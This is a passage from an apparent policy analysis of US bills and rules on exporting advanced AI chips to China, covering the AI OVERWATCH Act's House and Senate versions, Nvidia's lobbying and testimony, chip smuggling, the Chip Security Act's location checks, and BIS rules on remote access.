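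Such questions are hard to settle because, as Johnston points out, an influencer's paid post can look exactly like a personal opinion, whereas a company that buys a television advertisement against a bill must identify itself.

### Mast's replies

Mast blamed Nvidia for the campaign. He told Loomer that her case "isn't a serious argument" and that she was repeating Nvidia's lobbying points. He was more polite to Sacks, and praised Trump's earlier decisions to keep chipmaking tools and Nvidia's best chips from China. "You can advise him to sell H200 chips to China if you want," he wrote, "I advise the opposite."

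On January 17 Mast accused Huang and his "paid minions" of trying to sell chips by the million to Alibaba, Tencent and other firms that he called "Chinese military companies." He offered to debate Huang "anytime, anywhere." In another post he told the influencers that they should be embarrassed and that "you all made the same spelling error!" He also attacked Nvidia for its diversity policies and supposed political donations, which were unrelated to chip exports.

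Mast claimed more than the evidence supported. The spelling error appeared on two of the 12 accounts, and the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, wrote that nothing directly linked the influencers to a paid campaign. Nvidia did not answer the news service's questions.

His figure for the chips was closer to the truth. The licence records he published in November show that Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell millions of them to Chinese buyers.

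### Checking the campaign's claims

On January 15, the introduced text was the only public version of the bill, so it is the fairest one to compare with the posts.

| Claim in the posts | What the introduced text and the record show |
|---|---|
| Democrats were behind the bill | Mast wrote it, and every cosponsor was a Republican |
| Jeffries could "greenlight" sales to China | Congress could forbid a sale but not approve one |
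| House Democrats would get a veto over Trump's China policy | Blocking a sale would take both chambers and Trump's signature, or two thirds of each chamber |
| The bill would make it harder for Trump to restrict chips | BIS could still refuse any licence, and for a time would have to refuse all of them for covered chips |
| Trump was "aggressively blocking" China's access to the chips | His administration made H200 licences easier to get that same day |

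Loomer's claim about Jeffries gets the bill backwards. Suppose Democrats controlled the House and BIS proposed to license the sale of 50,000 H200s to a company in Shanghai. Jeffries could let the sale go ahead by not holding a vote on a resolution against it, but BIS would have proposed it and would issue the licence. If Trump did not want the chips sold, BIS would not notify Congress and Jeffries would have nothing to approve.

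Loomer also wrote that Democrats could delay Trump's "crackdown," but the bill would delay only approvals. BIS could still refuse a licence the day it received the application, without telling Congress.

Gevers imagined China bribing members of Congress to get the best chips. Under the bill, those members could at most vote against blocking a sale, which would leave China in the same position as without the bill. Mast's substitute of January 21, which banned Nvidia's best chips, made the claim even less accurate.

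The complaint about presidential power has more merit, because the bill would reduce Trump's discretion under the 2018 export control act. But Congress gave him that discretion by law, and none of the influencers who wrote of his *constitutional* authority explained why Congress could not take back some of what it gave.

The campaign did not do much damage in the committee, where only two members voted against the bill.

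### The groups that took sides

The bill was difficult to describe as a Democratic project because it had been endorsed by Microsoft, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), which takes a hard line on China, and American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants government to do more for American industry. Oren Cass, American Compass's chief economist, called the bill "how America First policy looks."

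Microsoft, which had also supported the GAIN AI Act, stood to benefit from Mast's bill because it competes with Chinese cloud providers and could probably qualify as a trusted United States person. Its endorsement shows that the technology industry was divided, but Microsoft's interest in the bill makes the endorsement less useful as evidence that the bill was good for national security.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, also supported the bill and used its fact sheet to make its case directly to the committee's Republicans.

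The free-market group Americans for Prosperity later opposed the bill. Its disagreement with American Compass reflects an older division among conservatives over how far the government should direct trade, and neither group needed Nvidia's encouragement to take its usual position.

Senator Jim Banks, who led the Senate version, also tried to answer the charge that the bill was anti-Trump. When he got it into the Senate's defence bill in July, his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) described it as a law that "codifies President Trump's restrictions" on the most advanced chips. That was true of Blackwell chips, but the description left out the H200, which Trump had decided to sell.

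### Sacks's departure and Nvidia's lobbying

Sacks had left his White House post by early June. In *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, Ma (2026) quotes him attacking a plan for the government to own shares in AI companies, on which he seemed to disagree with Trump. When Khawam described the administration's criticism of Mast's bill in March, the only example was Sacks's one-word comment, "Correct."

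Nvidia kept up its lobbying, mostly in private. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, invited Huang to testify at a hearing on AI on June 11. Huang replied in a letter that he was "unable to attend" (Nvidia, 2026). At the hearing, Warren accused him and the company of seeking "a blank check from the Trump Administration" to sell advanced chips to China, according to a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

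Huang had dinner with Republican senators the following month. In another statement on the Senate Banking Committee website, Warren asked whether he had been "lobbying senators to kill bipartisan bills" on chip exports. She had reason to ask, because Huang had also met Senate Republicans behind closed doors the previous December, when Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act.

By the end of September, Nvidia and AMD were pressing the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill, including the AI OVERWATCH Act (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). It made sense to lobby the White House, which had helped Nvidia defeat the GAIN AI Act a year earlier and whose threat to veto the whole defence bill, if made, might have frightened the negotiators.

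Nvidia's position grew much weaker in November, after allegations of spying and smuggling involving its chips. On November 10, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that three chip measures were candidates for the defence bill. A week later, Nvidia announced the end of its H200 shipments to China. It then reinstated Huang as chief executive, and on November 30 it expanded its programmes for complying with export controls (Bangura, 2026, *Nvidia announces new national security compliance programs*).

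### Banks and Huang on December 3

Huang finally appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, at a hearing titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Most of the hearing concerned smuggled chips, and Huang planned to tell senators that Nvidia had not knowingly sold chips to companies that diverted them to China, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

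Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists "to lobby against my bill and pressure me to abandon it." He then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

It is unclear which bill Banks meant. He had led both the GAIN AI Act and the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, and Faisal connects the question to Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act. But Congress had dropped that act a year before, so "now you're for it" makes more sense as a reference to the bill then being added to the defence bill. Banks may have thought of the two as a single effort.

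The $5 million figure comes from Banks. Companies report their total federal lobbying costs and list the bills they lobbied on, but they do not break down the spending by bill, so a total of that size would not show how much Nvidia had spent against any one bill.

It is also uncertain whether Huang had changed his mind. Banks understood him to support the legislation, but Faisal does not quote Huang endorsing it. The day before, ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) had described him as "standing firm" on selling chips to China.

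Those two positions can be consistent. A law against selling Blackwell chips to China would cost Nvidia nothing at first, because BIS was already refusing to license them. Huang could accept such a law, which would help calm an angry Congress, and still hope to sell older chips to China later. Support for the bill would be harder to reconcile with his objection in January to giving anyone besides the Commerce Department a role.

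The hearing did not persuade Banks. That evening he said on television that Huang knew chips had gone to China and wanted to sell more (PBS News, *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'*, 2026). He also told CNN that he saw "inconsistencies" in the testimony and thought there was a "good chance" Huang had lied to the Senate (Parks, *GOP Sen. Jim Banks says 'good chance' Jensen Huang lied to Senate*, 2026).

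## Smuggled and rented chips

Most of the questions senators asked Huang on December 3 were about chips that nobody had sought permission to send to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would do little about those chips, because it would govern how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles licence applications, which smugglers don't submit. Until November 2026, foreign data centres could also usually rent chips to Chinese customers without applying for a licence.

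### Three routes to American computing power

A Chinese company can buy American AI chips under a licence, buy them from a smuggler, or rent time on chips in another country. The House versions of the bill deal mainly with licensed sales.

| Route | Example | Effect of the House bill | Measure aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed sale | Nvidia sells H200s to a Shanghai cloud company | Notice to Congress, and a ban if the chips are restricted | AI OVERWATCH Act |
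| Smuggling | A buyer in Malaysia secretly sends its servers to Shenzhen | Already illegal; the bill adds no means of finding the chips | Chip Security Act |
| Remote use | A Malaysian company rents its B200s to a company in Beijing | No notice and no ban | BIS rule of November 2026; Remote Access Security Act |

The committee text and the June amendment include the ban on restricted chips, but the introduced text does not. None of the three covers rentals by an independent foreign company. Banks's Senate text also relies on export licences.

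A stricter law on sales could therefore push buyers towards renting. Suppose ByteDance wants B200s for its own data centre in Malaysia. It already needs a licence, as BIS reminded exporters in guidance on May 31, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Under the committee text, BIS would have to refuse that licence. But the bill would not stop a Malaysian company from buying the same chips and renting them to ByteDance.

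### How many chips smugglers move

Chip smuggling into China appears to be large, but nobody has a reliable count. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's reported Chinese sales in the quarter to October 2026 could represent 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, which is fewer than that median.

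The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had entered China illegally in three months. At an assumed price of $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server and the smuggler's markup, that would be about 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year at that rate. This rough estimate falls within the range for 2024.

Court cases give firmer but smaller numbers. In October 2025, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and illegal exports. According to the US Justice Department, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips. The department announced the case on December 8, 2025, the same day Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

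In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China. The prosecutors said the group had shipped goods through Malaysia and Thailand and had used a Tampa company that had "Realtor" in its name but did no real estate business. They also said agents had stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

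Legal sales might reduce smuggling, because a company that can buy an H200 openly has less reason to pay a smuggler for one. That would not help with Blackwell chips, which BIS will not license for China.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed International, a data-centre company in Singapore, is central to the inquiries into Nvidia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products and that the Commerce Department was investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the export controls.

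Megaspeed is suspected of sending chips to China. It is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to chips elsewhere, as McQue (2026) notes in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. Sending controlled chips to China without a licence was a crime throughout this period, but renting them to Chinese customers from Singapore was often lawful.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators inspections of Megaspeed's data centres had given Nvidia the impression that staff there "did not want us to look at some of the boxes." This did not prove smuggling, but it was evidently enough for Nvidia to give up a large customer.

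The inquiries also cover Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of connections to Chinese intelligence. Huang acknowledged personal misconduct but told senators that he had "never provided sensitive or confidential information to her." He said he had not believed she was a Chinese intelligence asset and the US government had never briefed him about her. The relationship matters to the chip inquiry mainly because lawmakers want to know whether it affected Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed.

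### The hearing of December 3

Huang came to the Senate Banking Committee two days after House lawmakers questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. Tim Scott of South Carolina, the committee's Republican chairman, listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways around the controls, according to Hendrix. Scott said Chinese developers were reportedly using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

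Huang told Scott he believed that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. This was a significant admission, because Nvidia had previously said it had found no evidence of chips being diverted there. Mollman doesn't report any estimate from Huang of how many computers were smuggled.

Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about this. "It was not a lie," he replied. "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China." Nvidia could have distrusted Megaspeed enough to stop selling to it without having evidence of diversion. Any general reassurance Nvidia gave after June 2025 is harder to defend, because by then its inspections had given it reason to doubt a major customer.

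In his opening statement, Huang similarly said only that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Under the export regulations, however, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. What Nvidia's staff saw at Megaspeed, and when, will therefore matter more than what Huang says he believed.

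Warren also asked whether Nvidia had understated the risk of Chinese military use in its licence applications. Huang answered that the company had argued the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. That answer does not rule out military use, because a military can use a chip without depending on it.

The Republicans were nearly as harsh as Warren. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Pete Ricketts of Nebraska questioned Huang's credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members, and that Katie Britt of Alabama suggested his mistakes came from arrogance. Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records. The same day, he signalled support for stricter chip laws for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico.

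Huang disclosed that Trump called him twice while he was briefly out of his job, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. The Commerce Department, which enforces the export rules against Nvidia, also reports to Trump. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

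### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is the main proposal against smuggling. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which Mast chairs, approved it on March 26, 2026. "If we're going to export advanced AI chips, we need confidence" that they will not reach the Chinese military, Mast said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

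The bill would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose among several kinds, including on-site inspections or inventories, statements from companies, and signals that show a chip's location. These methods differ greatly in strength, since a smuggler could sign a false statement more easily than fake a signal from a chip.

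Location checks can use the time that a message takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, which is consistent with a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 38 milliseconds to reply. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing the key. If a chip never replies, it may be in China, or the owner may have switched it off or kept it off the internet, so someone would have to go and check.

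Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the committee's version with the bill of May 2025 and found that the deadlines had grown:

| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
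| Adoption of suitable stronger mechanisms | Department must require them | Department may require them, up to 2 years after the study |

If the committee's version became law in December 2026, basic checks might start as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as December 2030, though the department could move faster. The requirement would apply only when a chip was exported, re-exported or transferred, so it would not automatically cover chips already in foreign data centres.

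Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones. Owners who know the date can move equipment in or out beforehand. This is a fair criticism of the wording, though the department could still order surprise visits. In Megaspeed's case, inspections made Nvidia suspicious enough to stop selling to the company but did not establish whether it was diverting chips.

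### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

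Huang told senators that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence, a system that helps identify where its chips are. His testimony makes it difficult to argue that location checks cannot work at all. It is less clear whether they work against a determined smuggler, particularly if the owner of the chips can decline to install the software.

Nvidia has publicly objected on security grounds. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that secret access points and remote "kill switches" in chips would give hackers and hostile governments something to exploit. Supporters of the bill can reply that checking a chip's location does not require the power to turn it off. That answers Reber on the basic checks, but it is less reassuring about the stronger mechanisms because the Commerce Department has not yet chosen them.

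Foreign buyers may also dislike telling an American company or the US government where their computers are. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and security risks in the H20. A timing check reveals only that a chip is within a few hundred kilometres of a server, and it does not need access to the owner's data. The bill's optional central record is more intrusive, because it would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants to make that record compulsory, mainly because it could later help to verify a treaty, but also because it would help to enforce the present controls.

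Cost is probably the weakest objection to software checks, since an H200 sells for $25,000 or more. Regular inspections across several continents would cost more, and honest customers would bear some of the burden. The sponsors argue that companies would benefit in return, and Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) predicts that better detection would allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries. But the bill does not require BIS to relax any controls, so chipmakers would pay for the checks first and might wait a long time for the benefit.

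Location tracking would also help BIS under the AI OVERWATCH Act, which requires "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" for each licensed sale. It could show that an H200 was still in a Shanghai data centre, but not whether the person using it worked for an online shop or for the army.

### The November rule on rented chips

Tracking does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, because the chips stay where they are supposed to be. Anthropic had cited a report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. BIS released a rule on this kind of access on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect on November 19.

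The rule regulates rental contracts only indirectly. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point.

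"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Dividing that by the ratings of the H200 and the B200 gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333 B200s

The limit is low for a company that wants to train a leading model; xAI's Colossus had the equivalent of 275,000 H200s. Data centres count together if their operator links them to share work, but an operator with ten unconnected sites could rent out about 7,500 H200s in total without reaching the limit at any of them. Those chips could not exchange results quickly enough to be of much use for training one large model, but each site could run a chatbot for users.

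The rule also requires licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-headquartered companies are exempt from this requirement if the shipments are properly reported, but they still need a licence to serve Chinese customers above the limit. The June text of Mast's bill predates the rule, so it could not have listed it among the controls that a trusted United States person may ignore. Such companies would probably remain subject to it.

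Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions." Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements could be contested. A court might have to decide whether renting out a chip that has not moved can count as a transfer, particularly if the original buyer exported it lawfully.

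### Exceptions and enforcement

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance, whose apps depend on such systems, but it is hard to police. A company could run recommendations on rented B200s during the day and train a language model on them at night, and the data centre's owner might not know unless it monitored its customer's work.

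BIS will review applications under the new control case by case, but it applies a presumption of refusal to sales to a Chinese company's own foreign data centre, so renting could remain the easier route to approval. Mast's bill would widen that difference for restricted chips by forbidding such sales but not rentals.

John Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that China had been using such loopholes "for years." The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and at their direction, although BIS normally writes the export rules itself. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

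### Bills on remote access

The Remote Access Security Act would write into law BIS's power to control the use of rented chips over a network, much as it controls chip shipments. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*). Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backs remote-access language in the Senate.

A law would be harder to undo than the November rule and could cover more. A future administration could withdraw the rule about as quickly as BIS issued it, without asking Congress. The rule also depends on an export, re-export or transfer abroad, so it does not appear to cover an American data centre that buys chips at home and rents them to a company in Beijing. Congress could give BIS clear authority over rented chips both abroad and in the United States, but BIS would still have to decide how to use it.

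In June 2026, Moolenaar and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer proposed the Cloud Security Act, a narrower bill for American cloud companies. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) describes compulsory identity checks on customers, while IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes voluntary reports of suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The bill may contain both, since a company could be required to identify its customers but free to choose whether to report suspected misuse.

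Identity checks raise privacy and cost problems. Cloud companies would have to collect ownership records from ordinary customers to find the few with a Chinese parent company, and small providers would find that harder than Amazon or Microsoft. Banks already do similar checks to prevent money laundering, which suggests the work is manageable. Their experience also suggests that customers would evade the checks by registering a new company in a third country and naming a local owner in its papers.

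## How the Senate version differs

Senator Jim Banks introduced a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, S. 4456, on April 30, 2026. It had three Republican sponsors (Banks, Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts) and three Democratic sponsors (Elizabeth Warren, Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto). The April bill was about as strict as Mast's House bill. The version that Banks got into the Senate's defence bill in July seems considerably milder, and his office presented it as writing President Trump's own policy into law.

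### Four versions of the bill

The published text of S. 4456 matches Mast's June amendment almost word for word. It has the same thresholds, certifications, cancellation of licences, freeze and exemption for American cloud companies. The amendment adds a joint resolution for blocking a sale and an annual Defense Department report on the Chinese military's use of AI.

The Senate Armed Services Committee reported the defence bill, S. 4784, on June 15, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Banks's measure was added a month later through a manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill propose together.

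On December 4, Faisal reported the main terms of the compromise between the two chambers, drawing partly on Bloomberg. Negotiators had not released it by then. In the table, the July column is based on the summary from Banks's office, and the last column is based on Faisal's report.

| Feature | Committee text, January 21 | S. 4456, April 30 | Senate defence bill, July | Compromise, as reported |
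|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned chips | Restricted chips, including Blackwell | Restricted chips, including Blackwell | "Most advanced" chips, including Blackwell | Blackwell-class chips |
| Length of ban | No end date; thresholds fixed for 24 months | No end date; thresholds fixed for 24 months | 18 months | At least 18 months |
| What Commerce certifies | At least: no help to China's military, no harm to US supply | No help to China's military; no harm to US supply, computing lead or security | No harm to US supply or foundry capacity; no breach of end-user controls; no unauthorised remote access | Not reported |
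| Review by Congress | 30 days, with a joint resolution | 30 days' notice, no joint resolution | Certification to Congress; no period given | 30 days to block a licence |
| Existing licences | Bill cancels them | Bill cancels them | Not in the summary | Not reported |
| Freeze on new licences | Yes, until after the strategy | Yes, until after the strategy | Not in the summary | Not reported |
| Exemption for US cloud companies | Yes | Yes | Not in the summary | Not reported |

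The gaps in the July column are hard to interpret. Banks's office had promoted the cloud exemption in April, so its absence from the July list of key provisions suggests that senators had dropped it. The absence of the licence cancellations is weaker evidence that they were dropped too. A sponsor who wanted to present the bill as Trump's policy would have good reason not to advertise a clause cancelling licences that Trump's officials had granted, even if it was still in the bill.

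### Notice without a joint resolution

Under S. 4456, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would send its certifications to the same two committees as under Mast's bill and wait 30 days before issuing a licence. The April text does not mention a joint resolution. Congress could still stop a sale during those 30 days by passing an ordinary law, which would need the same votes as a joint resolution and could also be vetoed.

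The omission matters less than it seems because Mast's June amendment provides no fast route to a vote. A joint resolution under it would have to go through the same steps as any other bill. The amendment does limit which licence details a resolution can include, and S. 4456 has no such limit.

S. 4456 also avoids the June amendment's problem with summer notices. It sets no separate deadline for Congress, so members could use all 60 days that BIS must wait.

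Leaving out the joint resolution made it easier for Banks to answer the complaint that Congress wanted a veto over the president. If Faisal's account of the compromise is right, though, the negotiators have restored a 30-day period in which Congress could block a licence, combining the House's form of review with the Senate's shorter ban.

### The 18-month ban

Like the House text, S. 4456 would ban restricted chips with no end date, and its 24-month period applies only to the thresholds. However, *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news article that the office reposted, reported that the July version would shorten the Blackwell ban "from two years to 18 months."

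Since the April ban had no end date, the change could be larger than a six-month cut. The Office of Senator Jim Banks said that the July version affirms Trump's policy of prohibiting these exports and "extends it for 18 months," which suggests that the ban would expire. Senators may instead have only shortened the period during which BIS cannot change the thresholds. Mast's original bill fixed its thresholds for 18 months, so the Senate may have returned to that number. In that case, the ban would continue after 18 months unless BIS raised the limits.

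The two readings can give different dates. Suppose the bill becomes law on December 21, 2026:

| Provision | If the strategy goes to Congress the same day | If the strategy takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| Ban that expires 18 months after enactment | June 21, 2028 | June 21, 2028 |
| Thresholds fixed for 18 months after the strategy | June 21, 2028 | December 21, 2028 |
| Thresholds fixed for 24 months after the strategy (S. 4456) | December 21, 2028 | June 21, 2029 |

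The office's summary does not give a start date for the ban, but a ban of fixed length would most naturally begin on enactment, as the one in S. 4456 does. If so, it would end seven months before Trump leaves office in January 2029. Under S. 4456, his officials would have at most a month to loosen the limits.

Blackwell sales would still need a license after the ban ended. BIS now reviews Blackwell applications with a presumption of denial, and that policy would apply until BIS changed it. If the July version keeps the April definitions, Blackwells would also remain covered chips, so Commerce would have to make its certifications before licensing them.

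But BIS could then do for Blackwells what it did for the H200 in January 2026. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips when Trump agreed to allow its sale to China. By mid-2028 the B200 will be well over three years old, and an administration that wanted to allow its sale could likewise argue that the chip was ageing.

Congress could renew the ban, most easily in an annual defence bill. It usually finishes that bill in December, so the last convenient chance before June 2028 would be December 2027, only a year after the ban began.

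An end date has some merit because performance limits go out of date quickly, and a permanent ban could eventually stop American companies from selling chips no better than those China makes itself. But Chinese companies might put up with a shortage more easily if they knew when it could end, and Nvidia would know when to start lobbying for sales.

### What Commerce would certify

The July certifications concern less advanced chips, such as the H200. Before approving a licence, Commerce would have to tell Congress that the exports will not:

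- undermine American supply;
- divert "global foundry capacity";
- violate existing controls on who may use the chips and for what;
- make it easier for unauthorised parties to use the chips remotely.

The House bill would require Commerce to consider whether a sale, such as 50,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai, would make American customers wait longer for chips. S. 4456 has a similar test, which also covers components such as high-bandwidth memory. Banks's office did not mention components in July.

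A foundry is a factory that makes chips for other companies, as TSMC does for Nvidia. If the 50,000 chips are already in a warehouse, selling them diverts no foundry capacity. If TSMC still has to make them, they could use capacity that would otherwise go to Blackwells, because the two are made with closely related processes. While TSMC is at full capacity, Commerce could certify a sale from stock much more easily than one that requires new production.

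Judging by the summary, the July test for end users is much weaker than the one in S. 4456, which has the same strict wording on military ties as Mast's amendment. The July test covers only whether the export would break existing controls, which BIS already has to enforce.

Tencent, which is on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, would probably fail the April test but could pass the July one. The existing controls do not bar buyers just for being on that list.

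The remote-access test would cover the Shanghai company's own customers. If a blacklisted university could rent time on the H200s, Commerce could not truthfully certify the sale. Like the House text, the test would not cover rentals by an independent company in a third country. According to Faisal, the compromise goes further, with language aimed at Chinese companies that use chips in foreign data centres.

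The January rule already covers three of these subjects: supply and foundry capacity, end users, and remote access. Under that rule, the exporter certifies them to BIS, whereas under the July version Commerce would certify them to Congress. Commerce's certification could be more reliable than Nvidia's because officials can use intelligence that the company does not have. But Commerce would also face weaker consequences for a false statement, mainly difficult questions at a hearing, while Nvidia could lose its licences.

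### Whether the bill codifies Trump's policy

Supporters of both Senate versions have said the bills would write Trump's policy into law. In April, FDD Action said the legislation would codify his "prohibition on exports of the most capable AI chips." In July, Senator Jim Banks's office went further and said the bill would codify the current controls "contained in the H200 rule."

Trump's policy has been to bar Blackwell sales to China and allow H200 sales under conditions. Mast's June amendment, used here as the House text, would write the Blackwell ban into law. Its computing limit of 21,000 matches the January rule's. Its ban on chips first marketed after January 1, 2026 also resembles BIS's statement that a chip had to be on sale when the rule came out, although BIS left that condition out of the regulation itself.

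The House text would be stricter than current policy even for Blackwells, because it allows no exceptions. Trump can currently tell BIS to approve a shipment of Blackwells as part of a deal with China. Under the House text, he would have to ask Congress to change the law.

The House text would undo much of what the administration has done on the H200. It would cancel existing licences and freeze new ones, and its test for military ties would then exclude some of the largest buyers. S. 4456 contains the same provisions, so FDD Action's narrower claim is fair. But the broader claim that Banks's office made in July would have been wrong about the April text.

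The broader claim fits the July version better. That version's certifications closely follow the January rule, and both use an idea from the GAIN AI Act, that exports should not leave American customers short of chips. Most of the existing H200 policy would survive if senators removed both the cancellation and the freeze. Keeping either provision would at least interrupt that policy and make the office's description misleading.

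Some of the rule's main conditions are missing from both S. 4456 and the House text:

- the cap on exports to China at half of a chip's American sales;
- testing by an independent American laboratory;
- the ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second on memory bandwidth.

Banks's office did not list any of them in July either. BIS could therefore drop the 50 percent cap after the bill became law. The supply certification might still restrain very large sales, but it sets no numerical limit.

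Neither S. 4456 nor the House text would require BIS to keep approving H200 exports. Both texts only limit approvals, so a later administration could reverse the permissive part of Trump's policy and return to a presumption of denial without asking Congress.

### An H200 sale under the House and Senate texts

Suppose the bill becomes law on December 21, 2026, and the administration submits its strategy the same day. Nvidia already has a licence to send 50,000 H200s to the Shanghai company but has shipped none. The company has no known military ties. The July dates below assume that senators removed the cancellation and the freeze but kept the 30 days' notice to Congress.

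| Event | House text, June | Senate version, July |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia can ship under its old licence | No | Yes, from December 21, 2026 |
| Nvidia can apply for a new licence with a chance of success | January 4, 2027 | December 21, 2026 |
| Earliest new approval, with notice to Congress on the day Nvidia applies | February 3, 2027 | January 20, 2027 |
| New approval if BIS first takes 90 days to review the application | May 4, 2027 | April 20, 2027 |

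S. 4456 has the same dates as the House text. For a new licence, Nvidia would wait only two weeks longer under the House text than under the July version. The difference for the old licence matters far more, because under the July version the company could ship all 50,000 chips without a new certification or any notice to Congress.

The gap would also widen if the administration took longer to submit the strategy. Under the House text, a year's delay would hold up every H200 licence for a year. The July version also requires a strategy but has no freeze, so the administration could submit it late and keep approving sales.

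### A Blackwell sale under the House and Senate texts

Nvidia has no licence to sell the B200, a Blackwell chip, to China. If the Shanghai company ordered 10,000 of them, BIS would refuse the licence application in 2027 under either text, as it almost certainly would under its present rules.

The difference would appear after the July ban expires. If that happens on June 21, 2028, BIS could have a new rule ready and notify Congress of the sale that day. It could then issue the licence on July 21, while Trump was still president. If a 90-day review had to come first, approval would come on October 19.

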